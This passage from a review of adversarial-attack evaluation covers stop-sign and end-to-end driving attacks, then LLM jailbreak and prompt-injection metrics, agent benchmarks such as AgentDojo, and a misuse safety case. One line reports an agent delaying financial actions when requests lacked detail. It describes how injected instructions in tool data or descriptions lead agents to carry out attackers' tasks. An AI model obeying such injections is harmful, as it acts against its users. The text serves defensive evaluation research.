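to stop. At a firm 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. An attack works if the tracker's list does not contain the sign when the car reaches this distance. After that the car cannot stop in time, even if the detector then finds the sign in every image.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

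Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published stop-sign attacks in five pairings with detectors. They recreated two of the attacks and got images of the third from its inventors. They printed the altered signs at full size, stood them at the roadside on a sunny day, and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They then ran each detector on the video and recorded how often it found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

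These measurements went into a driving simulator. As the simulated car approached a stop sign, the program randomly deleted detections at the rate measured for that distance. The car's other software was a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. Each attack had 10 runs at 25 mph, 10 at 30 and 10 at 35, with a different starting position each time. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

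The attacks succeeded against the detectors about 45% of the time on average, and the strongest succeeded 71.2% of the time, but none caused a violation. Wang and colleagues explain that this is because the tracker always had the sign on its list before the car reached its minimum braking distance. One attack hid the sign from the YOLO v3 detector in 53.1% of cases overall. But at 30 mph the system has to register the sign by the time the car is 15 metres away, and between 20 and 15 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of images.

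The 71.2% figure is even less alarming when broken down by distance:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The attack success rate is the average share of misses over the nine distance bands. Most of it comes from distances at which this detector, YOLO v2, could not find an ordinary stop sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%. The attack reduced detection only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter even at 25 mph.

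This detector was also poorly suited to the test. When the paper returns to the same attack, it omits 30 and 35 mph under a rule that excludes speeds at which the car failed to stop for the unaltered sign. The zero for the strongest attack may therefore be informative only at 25 mph.

The result also depends on how the car brakes. At 35 mph, an attack on a newer detector, YOLO v5, never made the car run the stop sign under firm braking with any of three tracker settings. With gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres to stop, and the attack hid the sign almost completely at that range. The car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving program.

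### Attacks designed with the vehicle in mind

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to take the whole vehicle into account. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average:

| Detector | Success against the detector, original | Success against the detector, redesigned | Violations with the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
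| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

At 25 mph, the original attack on YOLO v2 and the redesigned attack on YOLO v3 had almost the same success rate against their detectors, 71.2% and 70.4%. But the redesigned attack caused violations in 40% of runs, while the original caused none. A tester could not have predicted this difference from the detector scores alone.

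An existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs without any redesign, though the rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The redesigned version raised the average to 82%. The finding that published attacks had no effect on the vehicle therefore holds for stop signs, but not for everything a car has to detect.

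### When detection precision and safety part ways

Two years earlier, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, had found that detector scores could mislead in both directions. They attacked two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which use a pair of cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. For each of 600 recorded scenes, a planner took the detected objects and looked for a path to a point 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or a neighbouring one. They scored the results with three rates:

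- The **successful planning rate** is the share of scenes in which the planner finds a path.
- The **collision rate** is the share of those paths that lead to a collision.
- The **safe driving rate** is the share of all scenes in which the planner finds a path without a collision.

With DSGN and no attack, the planner found a path in its own lane in 96.5% of scenes, and 0.7% of these paths led to a collision. The safe driving rate was therefore 0.965 × 0.993, or 95.8%. The next table compares this rate with average precision, a standard detection score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there (here for the easiest class of objects):

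| Detector and attack | Average precision | Safe driving rate, same lane |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, tiny changes to every pixel | 22.0% | 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch at a random position | 53.2% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the direction of travel | 47.8% | 54.7% |

The pixel changes cut DSGN's precision by more than two thirds but had no effect on safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes mostly produced false objects at the side of the road, outside the car's planned path. The patch produced fewer errors, but some of them blocked that path.

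The safe driving rate fell to 54.7% almost entirely because the car found a path in fewer scenes. The planning rate fell from 96.4% to 57.5%, while collisions rose from about 1.1% to 2.7% of all scenes. The safe driving rate treats finding no path as just as unsafe as hitting something, so it should be reported alongside its two components.

The kind of error a car makes can matter more than the number of errors. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) bypassed the detector and fed false information directly to the software that controls a simulated car. They ran 18,356 crossings of one intersection, about half of them with errors that represented faults rather than attacks. Failing to detect another vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by about five. Shifting the perceived positions of objects 25 degrees to the right multiplied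 the odds by seven, but the same shift to the left made no significant difference. Errors about one particular car reduced the odds to a quarter of their normal level.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered signs could consistently deceive a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

Larger tests since then suggest that an attack's success on one system, as in the 2019 paper, is weak evidence that it will work on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models from leading brands past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made the signs using public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each.

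The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the remaining two, two different attacks hid a stop sign from the same car every time. No attack worked on the other three cars, so the overall success rate of 6.67% doesn't describe any of the four cars well. The average success rate in the original papers, which had mostly tested the attacks on other public detectors, was 51.6%.

Wang and colleagues think that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. To make the car see a sign that is not there, it has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, the chances are

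$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 50% and m = 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of making a false one appear. The detector score is 50% in both cases, so it greatly overstates the risk of a hidden sign and understates the risk of a false one.

A more detailed version of these formulas reversed the ranking of two published attacks by the same inventors. Against a detector whose workings the attacker knew, the hiding attack succeeded in 87.1% of images, about three times as often as the attack that creates a false sign. After allowing for memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign. Both estimates are calculations, and the tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks.

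Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks defeated had it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, which gives a car about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The team recorded whether the sign appeared on the car's display and did not measure braking.

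### End-to-end driving models

Many newer systems replace most of the chain with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands, so there may be no separate tracker to remove an error. Researchers test these models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model responds to recorded images, and its outputs do not affect later images. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so a bad decision changes every later image.

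Closed-loop tests have their own metrics. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses three from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. **Route completion** is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The **infraction penalty** starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The **driving score** is route completion times the infraction penalty. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The Bench2Drive test also reports a stricter success rate, which counts only routes that the car completes in time and without a violation (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

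Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of two end-to-end models and left their other sensors alone. Without an attack, the Transfuser model had a perfect driving score of 100. The score fell to 0.13 when they blurred every image and to 0.26 when they added severe electromagnetic interference to every image, but the car failed in very different ways. With blurred images, it covered 65% of the route and collected penalties equivalent to about 12 collisions with other vehicles. With interference, it hardly moved, covering 0.3% of the route, and so committed no offences.

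Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found the same split in a driving model built on a language model. The table shows four of the attacks they compared, with closed-loop results averaged over 10 routes:

| Attack | Open-loop success, daytime | Route completion | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0 |
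| One gradient step | 79.5% | 42.3% | 2.7 |
| PGD | 95.5% | 23.1% | 2.4 |
| Changes made by an image generator | 60.0% | 5.1% | 0.6 |
| Natural-looking colour changes | 32.3% | 0% | 0 |

The colour changes had the lowest open-loop success rate, but they made the car stand still, so it completed none of its routes. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a minor threat compared with driving off the road. That is reasonable on a quiet street, but a car that stops on a motorway can cause a serious crash, and a taxi that never moves is useless to its owner. Route completion and collisions therefore need separate viability thresholds.

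Attacks with similar success rates can also differ in severity. In *Off the Rails* (2026), one attack succeeded every time against four driving models, but the resulting collision rates ranged from 25.8% to 50.7%. An earlier attack with the same maximum perturbation size succeeded 85% to 100% of the time but lowered the models' driving scores by 16% to 34%, while the new attack lowered them by 40% to 80%.

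Open-loop scores can also mislead engineers choosing a defence. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained driving models on simulated scenes in which another vehicle behaves dangerously. For the model DiffusionDrive, retraining on scenes that were not tailored to its weaknesses gave the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test. But it did not improve closed-loop driving, where the model collided in 38.8% of runs, compared with 37.5% before retraining. Retraining on scenes tailored to the model reduced that rate to 19.2%.

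### The limits of simulation

Most of this evidence comes from simulated cars, often from very few runs. If a car stops correctly in all 10 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After three correct stops, as in each of the commercial tests, the limit is 63%. Showing that a car fails to stop at fewer than 1% of attacked stop signs would take about 300 runs without a violation.

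Results from a single route can also be erratic. Sahu and colleagues used one simulated route of 1,130 metres. Their second model, Interfuser, scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 under some kinds of interference. Transfuser scored 100 when severe interference affected every fourth image and 22 when it affected only every eleventh. These differences probably depend on which images the interference happened to hit, so the largest drops in score are better evidence than the ranking of the milder attacks.

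The simulator's assumptions can make attacks look weaker or stronger than they would be on a real road. In the stop-sign simulations, Wang and colleagues deleted each detection independently. Real images taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a sign in one is likely to miss it in the next. Long runs of misses, which defeat a tracker, may therefore be more common on a real road than in the simulation. On the other hand, a long-term memory for signs, which the simulated car lacked, would have made the redesigned attacks harder. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this simulator's results closely matched physical tests, but they say the effect of their attacks on real vehicles remains unclear.

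*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware for this reason. Such tests are slow. The commercial sign tests took more than two hours per car for three attempts at each sign, and the team estimated that 30 attempts would take at least 10 hours, during which changing daylight would make the results hard to compare. A practical compromise is to run hundreds of simulated approaches using detection rates measured on the road, then repeat a few with a real car, including some where the simulation predicts a failure. If only one of the two cars stops, the simulated violation rate needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

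## Language models and agents: severity, effort and finished tasks

Researchers who attack language models seldom report a perturbation size. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Of these papers, 66 report an attack success rate, 21 report a score for how harmful the answers are, and three measure how useful the model is. (The search dates from June 2025, so habits may have changed since.)

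The distance between two texts is a poor measure of what an attack can do. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, lists three ways to measure this distance. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts differ, the Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and a semantic distance compares their meanings. Changing "pay $100" to "pay $900" takes one substitution, while rewording the same request politely may take dozens of edits without changing the payment.

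Small changes do matter for some systems, such as a filter that labels messages "allow" or "block". Maloyan proves that if such a filter makes no harmful decisions on unaltered messages, and its decision on 90% of messages stays the same under any change of up to three characters, then attacks of that size succeed at most 10% of the time.

The proof does not cover the two main kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Both can be entirely new text, so testers limit the number of attempts, the time or the computing power instead of the perturbation size.

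### What a success rate hides

Suppose a tester attacks two banking assistants 100 times each, and 20 attacks succeed against each. A rude reply costs the bank $10 and a wrong payment costs it $1,000.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rude replies | 19 | 5 |
| Wrong payments | 1 | 15 |
| Total harm | $1,190 | $15,050 |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 50 | 2 |
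| Customers' requests completed during the attacks | 30% | 85% |

B does nearly 13 times as much harm as A and is far easier to attack. But A completes so few requests that the bank may have no use for it.

Even the success rate is uncertain, because it depends on which answers are counted as successes. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The rest mostly relied on earlier work or on whatever an automated evaluator classified as harmful.

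To see how much this matters, they collected 1,040 answers from two small models under the same attack and gave them to eight automated evaluators. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand. The table shows the success rates according to the hand labels and two of the evaluators:

| Who judged the answers | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
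| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-3 look safer than the human's labels do, because it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation makes the model look more dangerous, because it flagged 34 answers that the human had not counted as successful attacks. Of these, 32 appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

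The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers but disagreed on 39 of the 48 attacks that the human counted as successful. Agreement on obvious failures is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can recognise a success. The human labels come from one person and may be wrong, so they are only a reference point.

One evaluator rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if answers rated 3 or more counted, and 1.3% if only those rated 5 did. Choosing a cutoff involves judging how severe the harm must be to count, but the success rate does not show that judgement.

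### Weighting failures by severity

The simplest remedy is to multiply how often an attack works by how much damage it does. Maloyan defines the risk from an attack as

$$\text{Risk} = P_{\text{success}} \times \text{Severity}$$

where severity is the expected damage if the attack succeeds. For assistant A the average success costs $59.50, so the risk is 0.2 × $59.50, or $11.90 per attack. For B it is $150.50.

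Few testers can put a dollar value on a harmful answer. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, use graded judgements instead. They wrote 989 requests for help with money laundering, insider trading, insurance fraud and similar misconduct. Three language models act as judges and label each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with general, lawful information) or a harmful disclosure. They also rate its severity and note whether it includes a legal or ethical disclaimer. The score for one answer is

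$$s = \alpha\, p_{SA} - (1-\alpha)\, p_{HD}\, \bar{w}\,(1-\gamma \bar{d}) - \lambda H$$

Here p_SA, p_HD and d̄ are the shares of judges who chose "safe alternative", chose "harmful disclosure" and noticed a disclaimer. Among the judges who saw harm, w̄ is the average severity, with low, medium and high scored as 1/3, 2/3 and 1. H measures disagreement, from 0 when all the judges choose the same label to 1 when each chooses a different one. Dimino and colleagues set α to 0.5, γ to 0.2 and λ to 0.1. The **risk-adjusted harm score** is the average of s over all answers, and higher is better.

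| Judges' verdict | Score for the answer |
|---|---|
| Three see a safe alternative | +0.50 |
| Three see a refusal | 0 |
| Three see low-severity harm, no disclaimer | −0.17 |
| Two see medium-severity harm, one sees a refusal, no disclaimer | −0.28 |
| Three see high-severity harm, with a disclaimer | −0.40 |
| Three see high-severity harm, no disclaimer | −0.50 |

They tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, including one from their own employer. An attacking model could continue each conversation for up to five rounds. These are four of the results after the fifth:

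| Model | Attack success rate | Risk-adjusted harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.1% | −0.271 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 95.9% | −0.266 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 98.9% | −0.304 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 98.6% | −0.363 |

The first Nemotron model failed far more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B but scored 0.005 better, a gap too small to justify choosing one over the other. If answers that were not failures scored zero, the Nemotron model's average failure scored −0.28, compared with −0.34 for the Qwen model. The last two models failed almost equally often, but Olmo's score was clearly worse. A buyer who looked only at success rates would miss both differences.

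Dimino and colleagues' averages do not support their conclusion that longer conversations make failures more severe, not just more frequent. Between the second and fifth rounds, the success rate against Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B rose by 26%, from 76.3% to 95.9%, while its score worsened by only 19%. For seven of the other eight models, the score also worsened by a smaller proportion than the success rate rose. More failures of about the same or slightly lower severity would produce this pattern.

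The score has a more serious problem as a measure of expected harm, because good answers cancel out bad ones. A model that gives dangerous instructions half the time and ideal safe alternatives the other half averages zero, the same as a model that refuses every request. But criminals can use the dangerous instructions however well the model answers other people.

The weights are also hard to justify for deliberate attackers. A disclaimer reduces the penalty by a fifth, which may be reasonable for a careless user, but a disclaimer makes no difference to a money launderer. A high-severity failure counts only three times as much as a low-severity one, although financial losses can differ by a factor of thousands. A bank would do better to report the harm term separately and base the severity weights on its own losses, much as tests of fraud detectors measure attackers' profit in dollars.

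### Counting the attacker's effort

Cryptographers judge a code by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to jailbreaks. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

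Their unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and a TFLOP is a trillion of these. The **risk-compute curve** plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent per request. Each point corresponds to a limit on the number of attempts. **Compute to 50% risk** is the average computation at the smallest limit that lets at least half of the requests succeed:

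$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\right\}$$

where λ is the limit on attempts, R̂(λ) is the share of requests that succeed within it and C̄(λ) is the average computation. Suppose every attempt costs 2 TFLOPs. Out of 100 requests, 30 succeed on the first attempt and 25 more on the second. The first attempt costs 2 TFLOPs per request. Only the remaining 70 requests need a second, which adds 1.4 on average. The success rate is now 55%, so compute to 50% risk is 3.4 TFLOPs.

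Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts per request. A template attack reuses ready-made wordings, while a gradient-based attack uses the model's weights to search for an effective input.

| Qwen2.5 model | Template attack: success rate | Template attack: compute to 50% risk | Gradient-based attack: success rate | Gradient-based attack: compute to 50% risk |
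|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% | 20.0 TFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 81% | 173.7 TFLOPs |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 73% | 399.7 TFLOPs |

Under the template attack, the success rates are nearly the same, but the largest model takes 2.8 times as much computation to break as the smallest. The extra computation would not deter an attacker. A modern data-centre chip can perform hundreds of trillions of operations a second, so even 22.8 TFLOPs takes a fraction of a second.

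Part of the increase also comes from the target model's size rather than its resistance, because each attempt involves running the target, and larger models take more computation to run. If an attack succeeded on the second attempt against two models, the larger one would still have the higher compute to 50% risk. This affects the gradient-based attack most, because nearly all its computation goes into running the target, and the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Much of the twentyfold increase in the last column therefore comes from size alone. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to attack this way.

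The absolute figures are doubtful too. The compute for an attempt also includes running a judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text). One run of the judge should take about 32 TFLOPs by the paper's own formula, which is more than the total given for any of the three models under the template attack. Correcting this could also change the ratios between models, because the judge adds a similar amount of compute per attempt for each of them.

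The curves are more informative when the target's size stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The training slightly raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk with the template attack, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. But it made the model easier to break with the gradient-based attack, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. That attack never reached 50% against the original model.

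The computation an attack needed also depended on the kind of harm. With the safety-trained model, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. An average over all requests would hide that cybercrime, often the more damaging of the two, took less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest weighting successes by severity in future work.

All the models in these tests are small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters, and ten attempts is a low limit for a determined attacker. None of the attacks adapts to a particular defence. The count also leaves out human labour. Inventing the templates may have taken weeks, but anyone can now copy them in seconds. A defender estimating the effort behind an attack needs to count working time and money as well as computation, and to make separate estimates for the first attacker and for those who copy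 the method.

### Whether an agent still does its job

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a calendar or a bank's payment system, to act for its user. A successful prompt injection can make an agent send money to a stranger. An agent that does nothing is immune to such attacks but useless, yet it would get the best possible score if attack success rate were the only measure.

*AgentDojo* (2024) was an early test that checked both sides. It contains 97 realistic tasks for users and originally had 629 security test cases. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) uses pairs users' tasks with attackers' tasks in 949 combinations across office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Besides attack success rate, where a success means that the agent carries out the attacker's task, two scores describe an agent:

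- **Benign utility** is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when the material it reads contains an injected instruction.

An agent can pay the user's bill and also send the attacker money, so one run can count towards both utility under attack and attack success rate. Suppose that in 100 runs under attack, an agent completes the user's task in 80 and the attacker's task in 20. The number of runs in which it completes only the user's task could be as low as 60, if all 20 are among those 80, or as high as 80, if none are. Testers should therefore also report how often the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

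Developers have begun to publish utility results alongside security results. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a model for users' own devices, gives both attack success rate and utility under attack for a test on the 949 AgentDojo combinations, in which an attacking model gets up to six attempts. A separate privacy test counts leaks only among answers that are helpful enough, so a model cannot score well by giving useless answers.

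Some benchmarks still record only whether the attack succeeds. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds a measure of utility under attack to one of these, in which the agent summarises emails. Another language model checks whether the summary covers every relevant email. The check is lenient, because a summary counts even if the agent puts it inside a made-up tool call, where a real user might never see it.

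Defences can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents built on five models, using both a fixed set of attacks and attacks that adapt to the defended agent. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, one filter cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to 0%, but benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. If an owner needs at least 80% of tasks completed, this agent is below the viability threshold even without an attack.

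Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Suppose attackers target 1% of tasks, and adaptive attacks would succeed 30% of the time without the filter. The filter then prevents 0.01 × (0.30 − 0.082), or about 0.0022 successful attacks per task. If it reduces utility by the same 35.1 percentage points with or without an attack, it is worth using only when a successful attack costs more than the value of about 160 completed tasks. At $5 per task, that is about $800. The filter might make sense for an agent that can transfer a company's savings, but not for one that books meeting rooms.

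Fixed attacks make a defence look better than it is, as they do for image classifiers. On the older model GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work much better when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document or message asks, without naming an action. A test that uses only precisely worded tasks would therefore understate the danger to people who give looser instructions.

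An attack success rate of zero can mean that the agent hesitates to act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The testers told it to act without asking for clarification, which reduced these delays and made the test more informative about its resistance to attack.

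Results also depend on where the malicious text appears. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models identical malicious text either in the data that a tool returns or in the tool's description:

| Model | Attack success, text in returned data | Attack success, text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
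| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A test that used only returned data would rank Gemini-3-Flash as much safer than the other model. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two placements. For most models, however, testing only returned data missed little. The median gap between the higher of a model's two success rates and its rate for returned data was 1.4 percentage points. The average gap was 9.1 points, mostly because of a few models.

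Utility may be sensitive to details that have little effect on security. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) renamed a harmless tool in AgentDojo to include threatening words. The attack success rate changed by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error, while benign utility varied more. The agent still used the renamed tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs, so the agent avoiding the tool does not explain the difference in utility. Testers should repeat the utility measurement with small changes like this before blaming a defence for a loss of a few points.

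With enough measurements, a tester could calculate an agent's expected viable performance by replacing perturbation size with the number of attempts the attacker gets, and accuracy with the share of tasks the agent finishes safely.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, combines severity and effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include training to refuse, filters on questions and answers, identity checks and account bans. The safety case is meant to show that the assistant adds less than an agreed amount of expected harm per year.

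Experts prepare a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get them answered despite the safeguards, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-team member showing how many requests they got answered in a given time. The developer does not ban members' accounts during the test. Instead, it adds the time that evading a ban would have taken, as measured by a separate team.

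The next step converts time into harm. With a for the number of attempts at large-scale harm per year and D for the expected damage from each success, the expected annual damage is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest and p(t) is the probability of success after time t. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the **uplift**, the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper prints the wrong probability in its formula for the world without the assistant, but its definitions make the intended one clear.)

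Safeguards enter through the time they waste. If a person makes Q requests per week when nothing stands in the way, r requests take r/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) weeks, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where p_pre is the probability of success with an unprotected assistant and p_post the probability with a protected one. The person makes the same progress but takes longer.

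Suppose people make 100 attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. They give up on half of the attempts after 4 weeks and on the other half after 12. Evading the safeguards doubles the time everything takes, so people get as much done in 12 weeks with the protected assistant as in 6 weeks with the unprotected one.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
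|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 4 weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance of success after 12 weeks | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected damage per year | $5.5 million | $30 million | $12 million |
| Uplift per year | – | $24.5 million | $6.5 million |

If the agreed limit is an uplift of $10 million, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them. An attack success rate could not support this decision, because it doesn't measure how many people will try, how long they will persist or what a success would cost.

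The answer depends on inputs that nobody can measure well. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. In the example, a rise from 100 attempts to 130 is enough to push the uplift above $10 million.

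The probabilities of success come largely from expert judgement, since large-scale harm is too rare to supply much data. If the chance of success after 12 weeks with safeguards were 3% instead of 2%, the uplift would be $11.5 million. Few experts could confidently distinguish these two figures. A developer can report the uplift for the whole range of plausible values, but if some results fall above the limit and others below it, the calculation doesn't settle whether to release the assistant. Always choosing the most pessimistic value risks what Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf".

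The formula can also give safeguards too much credit. Suppose the safeguards wasted so much of users' time that their chance of success after 12 weeks fell to 0.5%, below the 1% for people with no assistant. The formula would then count the assistant as making those users less dangerous. Some might waste their time on it, but others would stop using it and continue without it. A cautious developer would set p_post no lower than the probability of success without the assistant.

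Shared jailbreaks are probably the greatest threat to the argument. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but if one person publishes a method that defeats the safeguards for any request, everyone's evasion time drops to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to keep looking for jailbreaks after release, both through its own attempts and on social media and black markets. The developer must correct the problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit, restricting access to the assistant if necessary.

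In the example, a published jailbreak raises the uplift from $6.5 million a year to $24.5 million a year. If it works for one month, the total for the year is $8 million, and if it works for more than about 2.3 months, the total passes $10 million. A one-month response time is therefore acceptable if the developer notices the jailbreak at once, but not if it circulates for six weeks first. The response times that the AI Village proposed for malware scanners have the same weakness.

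This estimate assumes that the harm rises immediately. Clymer and colleagues simulate a slower process, in which people have to keep working on their projects after the jailbreak appears, and in their example the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. But they also assume that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would need to replace it with one it had tested.

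The red team must also be at least as capable as the people it represents. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They recommend hiring skilled contractors, paying them for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. These precautions make the estimate for novices more cautious, but the case does not cover experts or well-funded groups. For them, it needs separate evidence that the assistant would add little to what they can already do.

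The method works best for harms that take weeks of work and many requests, because safeguards can then waste a lot of the attacker's time and the developer has time to respond. It is much weaker for a fraud that needs one convincing message, or for an agent that empties an account within seconds of reading a malicious email. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

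## What laws and standards now require

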